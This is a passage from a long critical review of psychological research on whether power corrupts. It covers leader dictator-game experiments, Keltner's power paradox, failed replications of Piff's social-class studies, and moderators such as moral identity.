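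Only the first experiment measured behaviour, and it compared the powerful with the powerless, so the gap in cheating could mean that the powerless were unusually careful. In 2017, Lammers and colleagues reused the speeding question from the second experiment and found only weak support. People who had recalled power rated speeding 0.32 points more acceptable on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.91. This was not a full replication, because nobody judged another driver, and testing for hypocrisy requires comparing how people judge themselves with how they judge others.

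Another paper co-authored by Stapel has had a proper retest. In 2009, Lammers, Janka Stoker and Stapel distinguished power over other people from personal power, meaning freedom from other people's control. They reported that the two had opposite effects on stereotyping but both made people readier to pursue rewards. Mayiwar and Lai repeated one of the experiments in 2019 and drew a more sceptical conclusion than the original researchers, who replied in *Social and Personal Power*. The original researchers argued that the difference in stereotyping had reappeared, and that it was weaker because the retest used an unreliable measure. They also counted the similar readiness to pursue rewards under both kinds of power as a successful replication. But two primes that do nothing would also produce similar results, and neither group differed from the neutral group on that measure. The original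 researchers blamed this on a change in the instructions.

An experiment with real money, also summarised in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, provides better evidence of hypocrisy. In 2012, Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval asked people what division of money would be fair in three games, had them play those games for money a week later, and then asked again. The people who changed their principles to fit what they had done were mainly those who had behaved more selfishly and had more bargaining power. The stronger side considered a division in its own favour fair, and the weaker side tended to agree. If power can change what both sides consider fair, a powerful person may take more than an equal would without feeling dishonest, and those who lose out may not object.

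## What do people do when the power and the money are real?

Rustichini and Villeval's players changed their idea of fairness after they had taken the money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) first asked students how a responsible leader should divide money. They then made some of the students leaders and tested whether those with more power were more likely to break the rule.

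Both experiments used versions of the dictator game. The researchers varied leaders' power by changing how many followers they had and how many ways they could divide the money. Followers always had to accept the leader's decision, so the experiments compare leaders who had more power with leaders who had less, not with people who had none.

### A single decision

In the first experiment, Bendahan's team randomly assigned 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders and the rest to be followers. They all sat in the same room, but leaders did not know which followers were theirs. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that everyone got 210, or take an extra 50 points at a total cost of 60 to the followers. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 points at a total cost of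 180. Taking extra points therefore reduced the group's total earnings.

Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of taking extra money. The chance was about 60% for leaders with either three followers or a fourth option, and 78% for leaders with both.

Each leader saw only one version of the game, and the instructions did not call any option selfish, so leaders were unlikely to be acting on a guess about what the researchers expected. To avoid giving leaders a hint, the researchers asked 90 other students how much power a leader would have in a similar game. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.7 for one follower and three options, 5.2 for three followers and three options, and 5.8 for three followers and four options.

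### Breaking a rule they had endorsed

The second experiment had 240 students, of whom 168 became leaders. Before anyone knew their role, the researchers asked the students what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default division, 16% chose the equal one, and 3% said the leader should take extra. The researchers told everyone these results, which served as the norm.

Each leader made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. They all began with one follower and three options. They could keep the default of 100 points for themselves and 70 for the follower, choose 90 each, or take 150 and leave the follower 10. Then 72 randomly chosen leaders gained power twice. In the second stage they got two more followers, and in the third they could also take 250 points and leave each follower 10. The other 96 leaders played the original game throughout.

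Breaking the norm against taking extra was common even among low-power leaders, but much more common among high-power ones. Among leaders who had not themselves recommended taking extra, 81% of those with high power did so at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those with low power, a difference of 27 points (interval about 14 to 41). About 52% of the high-power leaders took extra at least half the time, compared with 20% of the low-power leaders.

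The high-power leaders were already somewhat greedier in the first stage, when both groups had the same choices. This was probably chance, but it makes the change within each group a better guide than the final gap:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High power: took extra in all five rounds | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| High power: never took extra | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| Low power: took extra in all five rounds | 14% | 13% | 15% |
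| Low power: never took extra | 50% | 51% | 49% |

The results do not show that leaders become more corrupt the longer they hold power, a possibility Bendahan and colleagues raise. The low-power leaders also controlled someone's pay for fifteen rounds and did not become more corrupt. The high-power leaders changed their behavior when the researchers changed the game, most clearly when they introduced the new option. The effect of the extra followers in the second stage just missed statistical significance.

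### Honesty and testosterone

The researchers expected power to affect honest people less. Several weeks before the game, they measured the students' honesty with a personality questionnaire. Honest leaders took extra less often in the first stage, but their taking seemed to increase with power about as much as everyone else's. The estimate is imprecise, so each standard deviation of honesty could still have weakened the effect of power by up to about 30%.

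This result counts against disclosure, which predicts that power will bring out dishonesty mainly in people already inclined to it. A questionnaire is a weak test, since dishonest people can claim to be honest, but the researchers also measured behaviour. Before the game, they gave students a chance to keep money that another player had entrusted to them. Those who would have kept it took more as leaders from the start, but the researchers found no clear sign that power affected them more than the others.

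Testosterone did seem to matter. More power led leaders to take more, and this effect was more than twice as steep among leaders whose salivary testosterone was one standard deviation above the average as among those one standard deviation below. Men had over five times as much testosterone as women on average, but the analysis adjusted for sex. The researchers did not change anyone's testosterone, so some other trait that goes with it may be responsible. The result was also only moderately strong and came from a single sample of 168 people, so it needs repeating.

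### A model of the leader's choice

Bendahan and colleagues explain how power corrupts with a simple model. A leader starts with *L* points and decides how many units to take, *x*. Each unit gives the leader *l* points and costs the followers more than that. People accept taking up to a norm, *n*. Beyond it, each unit also has a psychological cost to the leader, *c*, which falls as the leader's power, *p*, grows. The leader's overall satisfaction, *U*, is then:

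*U*(*x*) = *L* + *l* × *x* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

The last term is zero for a leader who stays within the norm. Each unit taken beyond the norm adds *l* and subtracts *c*, so the leader does best by stopping at the norm if *c* is larger than *l*, and by taking as much as possible if *c* is smaller.

In this example with invented numbers, a leader starts with 100 points and can take up to 10 units. For each unit taken, the leader gains 5 points and the followers lose 6. The norm is to take no more than 4 units.

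| Psychological cost of each unit over the norm | Satisfaction from taking 4 units | Satisfaction from taking 10 units | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 (less power) | 100 + 20 = 120 | 100 + 50 − 30.6 = 119.4 | Obey the norm |
| 4.9 (more power) | 100 + 20 = 120 | 100 + 50 − 29.4 = 120.6 | Take the maximum |

The cost falls by only 4%, but the leader takes 10 units instead of 4, and the followers lose 60 points instead of 24. So a small psychological change could produce a large change in behaviour. Real leaders were less consistent. In the last stage, about four in ten high-power leaders took extra in some rounds but not in others.

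The important assumption is that the psychological cost falls as power increases, but neither experiment measured that cost. Bendahan and colleagues cite earlier research for this assumption, including Galinsky's 2006 experiments on perspective-taking, which have replicated poorly.

The model also does not show why the cost falls. Leaders might stop noticing what their followers lose, which would be transformation, or they might stop fearing disapproval, which would be disclosure. The second explanation seems less likely here, because all the leaders were anonymous, however much power they had.

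### Did power change the leaders or the temptation?

High-power leaders may have behaved worse only because they could take more money. The model does not support this explanation, because in it a leader who minds exceeding the norm more than they value the extra money will stop at the norm, however much more is available. If the model is right, the fourth option could have increased taking only by making leaders mind exceeding the norm less.

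But this holds only if people feel worse with every unit they take. Some people may feel bad about breaking a rule at all, but not much worse about breaking it by a lot. Suppose breaking the rule feels as bad to a leader as losing 80 points, however much the leader takes. That leader will refuse an extra 50 points and accept an extra 150, without any change in character or feelings. The experiments cannot distinguish this leader from one whom power has changed.

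The effect of extra followers has a similar problem. Bendahan and colleagues kept the followers' total loss the same so that leaders with more followers would not also gain more money. As they acknowledge, this meant each follower lost less when there were more of them. In the first experiment, when a leader took an extra 50 points, a single follower lost 60 points, while three followers lost only 20 each.

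The number of followers could change a leader's decision. A leader might dislike being better off than a follower, so that each point of difference feels like losing half a point. With one follower, taking the extra money leaves the leader with 270 points and the follower with 130. That difference of 140 makes the 270 feel like 200, so the leader divides the money equally and gets 210. With three followers, taking the money leaves each follower with 170. The difference is then only 100 and the 270 feels like 220, so the same leader takes the money.

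People seem more willing to take from many people than from one. The University of Zurich's *Generous with Individuals and Selfish to the Masses* describes an experiment with 640 students by the economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer and his team. Half the students could take up to half of what 16 others had earned, or about €100. More than half of them took the maximum, and almost all took something. Yet when the same students divided €10 with one other person, they generally gave some of it away. The sums were very different, so the number of victims may not be the only reason. But most of these students took a great deal as soon as they had the chance, even though they had not risen to power or held it for any length of time.

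Bendahan and colleagues suggest a better test, in which researchers would keep the options and amounts for one follower the same but give the leader more power over other people. If the leader then treated that follower worse, opportunity could not explain it.

### Does power change moral reasoning?

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues tested whether leaders' thinking changed outside the game. They repeated the first experiment at another European university, with 149 leaders in the final analysis. They gave leaders a test of moral reasoning after telling them how many followers and options they had, but before letting them divide the money.

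The test has three dilemmas. In one, a doctor must decide whether to give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. Leaders rated and ranked considerations by how much they mattered to their answer. Their score was the percentage of weight they gave to principles such as justice and the good of everyone, rather than to self-interest, other people's approval or existing rules.

Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower than those with one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The number of options made no clear difference to the score. For taking money, the pattern was the opposite:

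| Leader's power | Took extra money: Bendahan and colleagues | Took extra money: Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The fourth option again had a large effect, but the extra followers had no clear effect. The interval for the effect of followers, −19 to 13 points, excludes the increase of about 20 points in the original experiment, which leaves that effect in doubt.

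The lower scores on the moral test are the best evidence for transformation in any of these money games, because leaders had nothing to gain from how they answered. But the leaders who reasoned in a less principled way did not take more money as a group, and those with the fourth option took more without reasoning differently. Opportunity therefore seems to explain the change in behaviour better than transformation does. Leaders with four options chose the smaller amount of extra money about as often as those with three (29% and 25%), and another 22% of them chose the larger amount. This fits the idea that 150 points tempt some people who would turn down 50, though the largest amount may instead have made the smaller one look modest.

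Giurge and colleagues suggest that having more followers makes leaders more selfish by weakening their moral reasoning. The evidence for this is poor. The link between moral reasoning and how much leaders take disappears in some versions of their analysis. Their scale of selfishness also ranks the equal division as more selfish than the default, even though the leader loses money by choosing it. Where the researchers recorded session size, leaders with three followers tended to be in larger sessions, which might have affected their answers.

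The researchers had left out 14 leaders whose sessions were too small for anonymity. With those leaders included, the fourth option no longer had a statistically significant effect on the researchers' scale. The researchers suggest that leaders may take less when they can work out who their followers are, but 14 people are too few to establish that.

### Power over another player's winnings

In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, Wildschut and Insko (2025) came closer to keeping the temptation constant. They had 398 students at the University of Southampton play a prisoner's dilemma once, for credits that they could exchange for a reward. Each side chooses whether to cooperate or compete. Competing earns a player more whatever the other side does, but leaves the other side with fewer credits. Some players had more power than their opponents because they could have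 more effect on either the opponent's credits or their own.

Overall, 80% of high-power players competed, compared with 65% of low-power players and 57% of players with equal power. High-power players cared more than low-power players about out-earning the other side, but they were not clearly more distrustful, so they do not seem to have been competing in self-defence.

The most useful comparison is between players who had more control over the opponent's credits and players with equal power. In both groups, a player who competed gained 20 credits and the opponent lost 40. Yet among students playing as individuals, 84% of the high-power players competed, compared with 43% of the equal-power players. A bigger reward cannot explain this difference, since both groups gained the same amount by competing.

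The two situations still differed in what players could gain from mutual cooperation. The payoffs imply that equals would earn 60 credits each if both sides cooperated and 40 each if both competed, while a high-power player would earn 50 in either case. An equal might therefore cooperate in the hope that the other player would do the same, but a high-power player had nothing to gain from that. Low-power players had the same payoffs as equals and were not significantly more competitive. So the high-power players may have competed more because they did not need the other side's cooperation, as is often the case for people with real power, rather than because power had changed their motives.

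Wildschut and Insko also told about half of the students that they belonged to a group of about ten, which would play against another group and decide by majority vote. These students never met their groups, but 74% chose to compete, compared with 63% of those playing as individuals. Among high-power players, the difference almost vanished, at roughly 81% and 79%. These results give no reason to expect a committee to use its power more gently than one person would.

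Real groups have also behaved harshly. Wildschut and Insko describe a 1983 experiment in which groups folded origami figures to earn money. One group could confiscate what the others had made, and Insko's team wrote that this group treated the others with "remarkable callousness". Neither experiment directly tests corruption, because the researchers did not first establish what the players considered fair.

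### Power at work and in daily life

The money games changed how much power people actually had. *Being the boss is not always good* describes a field experiment that changed only how powerful people felt. Foulk and his colleagues followed 108 managers and leaders from various industries over ten workdays. On half of the days, participants did a task designed to make them feel powerful, and on the other days they did a neutral task.

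The managers reported treating their co-workers more abusively on the days when they did the power task. They also reported more rudeness from their co-workers, and these bad interactions left them feeling worse at the end of the day. Foulk's explanation is that feeling powerful makes people more distant and leads them to expect others to try harder to please them. The effect on abusive behaviour was weaker among agreeable managers.

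The researchers compared each manager with the same manager on other days, which rules out selection. This also largely rules out opportunity, since a manager's authority did not depend on that morning's task. If the result is right, feeling powerful made people behave worse in jobs where they could do real harm. However, the managers reported their own behaviour, and reports from their co-workers would have been more convincing. A manager who had just been thinking about power might have been quicker to describe an ordinary argument as abusive, or might have given the answers the study seemed to expect.

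Smith and Hofmann (2016), in *Power in everyday life*, measured power and the feeling of it without changing either. They sent 210 American adults five short surveys a day for three days and collected reports on 2,502 moments. In each report, people said how powerful they felt and whether they had power over someone, someone had power over them, or neither. They decided for themselves what counted as power.

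Medical Xpress' *How individuals experience the psychological effects of power and powerlessness* (2016) also reports that almost half of the participants had power over someone at least once, often outside work. At those moments they felt closer to other people and more responsible for them, which is not what Magee and Smith's social distance theory would predict. Being under someone else's power had larger effects than having power, and made people more stressed, tired and helpless. People's feelings of power depended more on the situation than on stable differences between them.

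Giurge and colleagues object that this kind of study cannot show cause and effect. People may be given power over others because they already feel responsible for them. Parents have power over their children but do not love them because of it. Smith and Hofmann also studied feelings and relationships, not wrongdoing, and a boss who feels responsible for an employee can still cheat on expenses.

The idea that power can make people feel responsible has other support. Tost and Johnson (2019), in *The prosocial side of power*, argue that people with formal power over subordinates become aware that the subordinates depend on them, and so feel responsible for them and show more solidarity with them. Organisations also have norms about using power kindly. The money games removed most of these influences. Unlike heads of department, the leaders in Bendahan's study did not know who their followers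 were and would never have to manage them again.

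## Do people gain power through qualities that power then destroys?

Managers who feel responsible for their staff may have been promoted partly for being considerate. Dacher Keltner, the lead author of approach-inhibition theory, thinks people usually gain power this way and then stop being considerate. In *The Power Paradox* (2016), a book for general readers, he wrote that "the experience of power destroys the skills that gain us power." In the extract Fair Observer published, he adds that people rise through empathy, generosity and gratitude, and become greedy and rude once they feel powerful.

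The paradox combines the claim that groups give power to attentive and generous people with the claim that power then makes them less so. Either could be true without the other. If both are true, the way people are selected for power explains little about why some abuse it, because the worst bosses began as good colleagues. A firm could not protect itself by promoting its kindest staff, since they would become less kind in the job.

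### Popularity among students

Keltner bases his claim about who gains power partly on studies of people who live or study together. In WNYC's *The Perils of Power*, he said dozens of studies show that empathetic, open and curious children rise in their classmates' esteem.

*Who Attains Social Status?* (2001), one of the main studies of student residences, supports only part of this. Cameron Anderson, Oliver John, Keltner and Ann Kring studied the members of a fraternity, a sorority and a mixed dormitory. Outgoing students had higher standing among their peers, and anxious men had lower standing. Agreeableness, the personality trait that covers kindness and cooperation, did not predict standing in either sex. The students seem to have rewarded sociability rather than generosity.

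Studies like these also measure esteem, which is status rather than power, since a popular student has no control over anyone's pay. Keltner uses the word "power" more broadly than most of his colleagues do. He told Shrink Rap Radio that it is about lifting up the interests of others, and The Marginalian (2016) quotes him as writing that people gain it by improving the lives of those around them. If power means doing people good, then generous people have it by definition. In Hidden Brain's *The Perils of Power*, Keltner accepts that a coercive, Machiavellian strategy also works in some settings. To test Acton's claim, researchers need to know who ends up controlling jobs, budgets and punishments, which dormitory studies don't measure.

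### Fourteen years after university

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) studied careers instead, in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. They used personality questionnaires that students at three American universities had filled in between 1999 and 2008. In 2018 they contacted the same people, and 457 of those who replied had suitable jobs. These graduates reported how much influence they had over decisions, how much control over subordinates, and how high they ranked.

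People who had been outgoing as students now had more power, with a standardised slope of 0.25 (roughly comparable to a correlation). Those who had been disagreeable, meaning quarrelsome, cold and selfish, did not have clearly more power than others (slope 0.05, interval −0.04 to 0.14). The result was similar in a separate sample of 214 graduates, whose co-workers also rated their power (slope 0.02, interval −0.12 to 0.15). Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very agreeable or very disagreeable people, and disagreeable people had no clear advantage even in aggressive workplaces.

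Behaviour at work in the second sample suggests why:

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with earlier disagreeableness | Correlation with earlier extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Building useful alliances | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Caring for and helping others | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Doing the job well | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

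Disagreeable people intimidated their colleagues more, which was associated with having more power, but helped them less, which was associated with having less power. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Outgoing people did more of everything that was associated with having power.

The measured correlation between helping and power is probably too high. The graduates chose the co-workers who rated them, and the same co-workers judged both the graduates' power and their behaviour. Someone who admires an influential colleague may also describe that colleague as caring.

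These results are evidence against selection, at least for selfishness and aggression in ordinary careers. They are also evidence against Keltner's claim about who rises, because agreeable students gained no advantage either. Anderson and colleagues conclude that nasty people reach the top just as often as nice ones.

Anderson and colleagues also suggest that powerful people's bad behaviour may be caused by their position, but their results don't show this. Someone who was already nasty at university and then rose at the average rate would be a nasty boss without having changed.

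### Psychopathic traits and the very top

Newspapers have reported that one in five chief executives is a psychopath. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) tested the idea behind such headlines in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, a meta-analysis of psychopathic tendencies and leadership. They analysed 92 studies of tendencies that combine boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy but are milder than a clinical diagnosis (Iowa State University, 2018).

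People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but slightly less effective as leaders. The advantage appeared among men. Women with these tendencies, but not men, received worse ratings as leaders. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Landay and Harms say that nobody can be sure what the average chief executive is like, but that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath. They are more worried that employers do nothing to screen out dangerous men.

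This small advantage is compatible with Anderson's results. Boldness resembles extraversion, which helped people gain power, while the lack of empathy resembles disagreeableness, which did not. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found a similar pattern. Narcissists were more likely to become leaders, and their extraversion could explain why. Groups may choose people for their confidence and sometimes get ruthless leaders as a result. That would also fit Kim and Guinote's finding that dominant employees were more likely to hold authority.

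This research provides little evidence about the most powerful people. Anderson's graduates were about 38 on average, and few are likely to have been running large companies. Weak tendencies can also matter more at the extremes. Suppose the true correlation between disagreeableness and power were 0.14, the top of the interval in the larger sample, and both followed a bell curve. Among the most powerful one in a thousand people, about 12% would come from the most disagreeable 5% of the population, compared with about 7% if the correlation were 0.05. These calculations assume that the same relationship holds at the highest levels of power, which nobody has shown. A founder who keeps control of a company, or a general who takes over a country, may rise in quite different ways. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly cover electoral politics, although he expected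 disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies.

### The leader and the extra cookie

Keltner's evidence that power erodes consideration includes the often-told experiment in which the person in charge of a small group takes an extra cookie. The experiment seems never to have been published in full. Keltner's 2003 paper on approach-inhibition theory cites it as an unpublished manuscript that he and a colleague named Ward wrote in 1998. Without a full report, other researchers can't check how many groups took part, or whether the people scoring the videotapes for crumbs and lip-smacking knew who was in charge.

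The details also vary. In the 2003 paper, three people share a plate of five cookies. In the book extract, there is one more cookie than there are people. Keltner gave PBS the figure of two-thirds, but in the book he says that leaders were nearly twice as likely to take a second cookie. If he means twice as likely as each of the others, the leader of a group of three would take it about half the time, not two-thirds. The experiment may well have found what Keltner says, but until someone publishes the data or repeats the experiment, it is hardly better evidence than an anecdote.

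### Expensive cars and children's sweets

Much of the rest of Keltner's case is about rich people. In the book he treats wealth, education and prestige as forms of power, and he relies on research he did with Paul Piff. Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012) reported seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, and all seven supported the claim in the title.

Two studies took place on Californian roads, where observers graded passing cars from 1 to 5 by how expensive they looked. At a junction, drivers of higher-grade cars were more likely to cut in before their turn. At a pedestrian crossing, a member of the research team stepped forward as each of 152 cars approached. Drivers of the highest-grade cars failed to stop 46.2% of the time, while drivers of the lowest-grade cars always stopped. Each grade averaged only about 30 drivers, so a handful of them could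 have changed those percentages a lot.

In the sweets study, the researchers changed how privileged the students felt by having some compare themselves with people at the bottom of society and others with people at the top. The experimenter then offered them a jar of wrapped sweets that were supposedly for children in a nearby laboratory, though the students could take some if they wanted (procedure reproduced in *The rich behaving badly*, Bownds, 2012). Those made to feel well off took 1.17 sweets on average, and those made to feel badly off took 0.60.

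Keltner describes this as taking candy from kids, but the students had permission. They also reported how much candy they had taken, so the study could have missed anyone who took more than they admitted. And because there was no neutral group, the difference may have arisen because feeling badly off made students take less. Many studies that prime power have the same problem.

Gregory Francis, a psychologist at Purdue University, argued in a 2012 letter to the journal that seven successes in seven studies were too many. Small studies often miss real effects. If each of seven studies had a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, all seven would succeed only about 3% of the time. Francis estimated the chances for these studies from their published results and concluded that publication bias had affected them.

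Piff and colleagues replied that such calculations are faulty when they depend on the effects observed in a small number of studies. Their objection was reasonable, because when a study measures an effect imprecisely, any estimate of the study's chance of success based on that effect is imprecise too. Francis's argument was a reason for suspicion, but repeating the studies was a better way to find out whether he was right.

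### Repeating the studies

In *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated both driving studies with larger samples and plans registered in advance. They found no evidence that drivers of expensive cars behaved worse. Paul Smeets, a team member, told Stofberg (2023), in *Replication of research*, that they found no difference in Maastricht, Aachen, Rotterdam or Berkeley. He also said that the original researchers no longer had their data, but the article gives only his side.

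*The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023) describes another repeat of the crossing study, in a small Austrian city. Of 374 drivers, 72 failed to stop. Each step up the five-point scale multiplied the odds of not stopping by about 1.1, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.5. This result doesn't rule out a modest effect, particularly as few of the cars were expensive. Several other studies have found that upper-class people behave worse, but the original difference between 0% and 46% did not reappear in the direct repeats.

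Researchers have also retested two of the laboratory results. Piff's team reported that thinking about the benefits of greed made lower-class people as willing to behave unethically as upper-class people. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) repeated that study four times in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed*. When they pooled their results with the original ones, that effect disappeared, according to FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*.

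The other, much bigger retest was *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025), which had 33,536 participants in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. Among other things, it repeated Piff's study of lying in a hypothetical negotiation, originally done with 108 people. People of higher social class were slightly less willing to deceive the other side in India (slope −0.12) and very slightly less willing in the United States and France (both −0.03). There was no reliable difference in Switzerland.

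Batruch and colleagues did confirm one part of Keltner's account. In every country except Switzerland, people of higher class felt more entitled and scored higher on narcissism. In the United States the slopes were 0.25 and 0.27, much larger than any the team found for unethical behaviour. Evidently, people can feel that they deserve more without being more willing to lie to get it.

The findings on compassion gave less support to Keltner, who writes that poor people clearly feel more of it in daily life. In the American sample, people with lower incomes reported more compassion, but the slope was only −0.03, and there was no reliable difference in the other three countries. When the researchers pooled all four countries and tried nine measures of class, higher-class people reported more compassion on eight of them.

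### Are rich people less generous?

*A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) found that people of higher class were generally more likely to give to charity and to volunteer, and gave a larger share of their income. They were also more trusting and more trustworthy in an economic game with a stranger. The paper's eight studies used large surveys from several countries, the biggest with over 37,000 people. If wealth made people care less about others, we would expect rich people to give and help less, not more.

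Volunteering is easier for people with free time and a car, so these surveys don't show that rich people have kinder motives. But the surveys are hard to reconcile with the idea that privilege generally makes people selfish. *Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis of 471 studies with 2.34 million participants, also found that people of higher class were slightly more inclined to help others, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), whose researchers led the work.

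Generosity is also not the same as honesty, since an embezzler may give to charity. Two survey experiments by Gsottbauer and colleagues (2022), with more than 11,000 participants, are more relevant to honesty. They found no evidence that people of higher status behave less ethically. In *Reproducibility and Robustness Replicability of Gsottbauer et al. (2022)*, Akhtar and Ye (2023) reproduced nearly all the figures and tables from the original data and code.

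These studies don't address some of the evidence in Keltner's book. He cites a survey of over 43,000 American adults in which wealthy people were more likely than poor people to have shoplifted. Shoplifting is clearly wrong, but the survey relies on people admitting to theft, and wealthy people may feel safer doing so.

### Why wealth is a poor substitute for power

Even if Piff's results had held up, they would have been weak evidence about Acton's claim, because money gives people power only when they use it to control something that others need. A lottery winner with no employees may have less power over other people than a badly paid prison officer. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who earns a good salary but has little say in her own firm. Money mainly buys independence, which protects people from others' control but doesn't let them control anyone else.

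The car someone drives is an even less direct measure of power, because people sometimes buy cars they can barely afford. At a crossing, the driver of an old Ford also has as much power over a pedestrian as the driver of a new Mercedes.

Wealth isn't randomly assigned either. Ruthlessness might help some people get rich, while a comfortable childhood might make others trusting, and a survey of adults would mix the two effects. Batruch and colleagues included the sense of power among their nine measures of class, and the effects mostly ran in the same direction across measures. But people can feel powerful without having power, so these results are only partial evidence about power itself. The failed replications therefore remove much of Keltner's evidence that power erodes consideration, but they don't show that the claim is false.

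### The same people before and after

A better test would measure how considerate people are before and after they gain power. Anderson's study comes close, although he and his colleagues designed it to answer a different question. They measured the graduates' personalities again in 2018. As students, the people who later became powerful had been no more agreeable than the rest. If power had made them selfish and cold, they should have been more disagreeable than their less powerful peers by 2018, but they weren't.

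The co-workers' ratings also fit badly with the paradox. The powerful graduates already had power when their co-workers rated them, and the co-workers described them as more caring than less powerful people, though also as more intimidating. If power had destroyed their consideration for others, they should have seemed less caring.

This evidence has limits. The graduates rated their own personalities, and a manager who has stopped listening to people may not have noticed. Friendly co-workers may have rated the graduates too generously. A general personality questionnaire could also miss a narrower change, such as a new willingness to pad expenses. But unlike the studies of cookies, cars and sweets, this evidence comes from people with real jobs and subordinates, many of them years into their careers.

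## Why does power corrupt some people and not others?

Anderson's graduates were no more disagreeable, on average, after gaining power, but an average can stay the same while some people get worse and others get better. Psychologists call anything that changes the size or direction of an effect a moderator. They have looked for moderators of power's effects in the people who hold it, such as their values, and in the power itself, such as how people gained it.

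Differences in how power affects people bear directly on the idea that it lets them act on motives they already had. If that idea is right, power should do the most harm in people with selfish motives, and it might even improve the behaviour of the rest.

### Sitting in the professor's chair

Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh published the classic experiment in 2001. They used a questionnaire to identify communally minded students, who help others according to need, and exchange-minded students, who keep track of favours and expect a fair return. Each student sat in a professor's office, either in the professor's chair or in the visitor's chair across the desk. The student then chose some tasks from a list and left the rest for another participant.

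Among students seated in the professor's chair, the exchange-minded took the easier tasks and the communally minded took the harder ones. Nobody had mentioned power, so the students had fewer clues to the study's purpose than people asked to write the usual essay about power. Students in both chairs could give themselves the easy tasks, so opportunity can't explain the difference.

But the professor's chair could only remind students of power, not give them any, and studies of such subtle reminders have a poor replication record. In Bargh's most famous experiment, students who had read words connected with old age walked away more slowly. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012, using infrared sensors to time the walkers, and found the effect only when the experimenters expected it. The chair result may be sounder, but it needs a large replication. Taking the easier task also breaks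 no rule, so the experiment shows selfishness at most, not corruption.

### Moral identity

In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) measured moral identity in 173 working adults and 102 students. Moral identity is how important being caring, fair and generous is to a person's view of themselves. In the adults, feeling more powerful went with more self-interested behavior at work among those with a weak moral identity, and less among those with a strong one.

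The students wrote about either a time they had power or an ordinary day. They then played a commons dilemma, a game in which people can ruin a shared resource by taking too much. Each student could take up to ten points from a pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

| | Weak moral identity | Strong moral identity |
|---|---|---|
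| Wrote about an ordinary day | About 6.5 points | About 6.5 points |
| Wrote about having power | About 7.5 points | About 5.5 points |

The comparison with a neutral group suggests that recalling power moved the two kinds of student in opposite directions from the same starting point.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* attributes the difference to moral awareness, meaning whether people notice that a decision has a moral side. Feeling powerful increased this awareness in people with a strong moral identity and reduced it in people with a weak one. If that is right, power changes how people see a situation as well as removing restraints, so it does more than reveal the character they already had.

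The experiment has the usual weaknesses of the recall prime. A student who values being caring may also believe that powerful people should set an example, and act on that belief. No one seems to have published a large direct replication of this experiment or of Chen's.

Other teams have found similar patterns with other methods. Côté and Kraus found that power strengthened the link between wanting to help people and reading them accurately. Marius van Dijke and three colleagues studied helpful behaviour beyond an employee's formal duties. According to Rotterdam School of Management's account of their work, power makes less selfish people more helpful and selfish people less helpful. *Ranking Low, Feeling High*, their paper, separates felt power from rank. Fair treatment brought out helpfulness in people who felt powerful but ranked low, so a senior post may not have the same benefit as a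 feeling of power.

### Why didn't honesty protect Bendahan's leaders?

The honest leaders in Bendahan's study took less at first, but the amount they took seemed to rise with power about as much as it did for everyone else. This appears to contradict DeCelles's finding that power made people with strong moral identities take less.

The two teams measured different traits, and someone who gives honest answers on a questionnaire may not care much about being generous. More importantly, the temptations differed. DeCelles's students could take the same ten points whether or not they had written about power, whereas Bendahan's leaders got new options, including one worth much more money. Many honest people would refuse a small sum and accept a large one. Character could therefore matter a great deal when the temptation stays the same but protect people little when it grows.

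Moral awareness may also have mattered less in Bendahan's game, because the researchers had told all the leaders what most students thought a responsible leader should do. A leader didn't need a strong moral identity to notice that taking extra was wrong.

A third possibility is that power first brings out people's values and then, over years, wears them down. Giurge and colleagues found less principled moral reasoning among leaders with more followers, which suggests that values can shift. In German data that link employees to their employers, people who had supervised others for longer, or had wider supervisory duties, showed less of one kind of altruistic behaviour. But this may be because the most helpful people leave management sooner. To show that power wears values down, researchers would have to measure the same leaders' values repeatedly over several years.

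Moral character may also make less difference than DeCelles's experiment implies. In Bendahan's estimate, each standard deviation of honesty weakens the effect of power by at most about 30%. At that upper limit, a leader two standard deviations above average would still respond to power 40% as strongly as an average leader. Power would make leaders behave better only if they were more than three standard deviations above average, as about one person in two thousand is. Bendahan's results deserve more weight than DeCelles's because the leaders had real power over real money. Character is probably a better predictor of how people behave when they first get power than of how they react to getting more.

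### Power over others and control over one's own life

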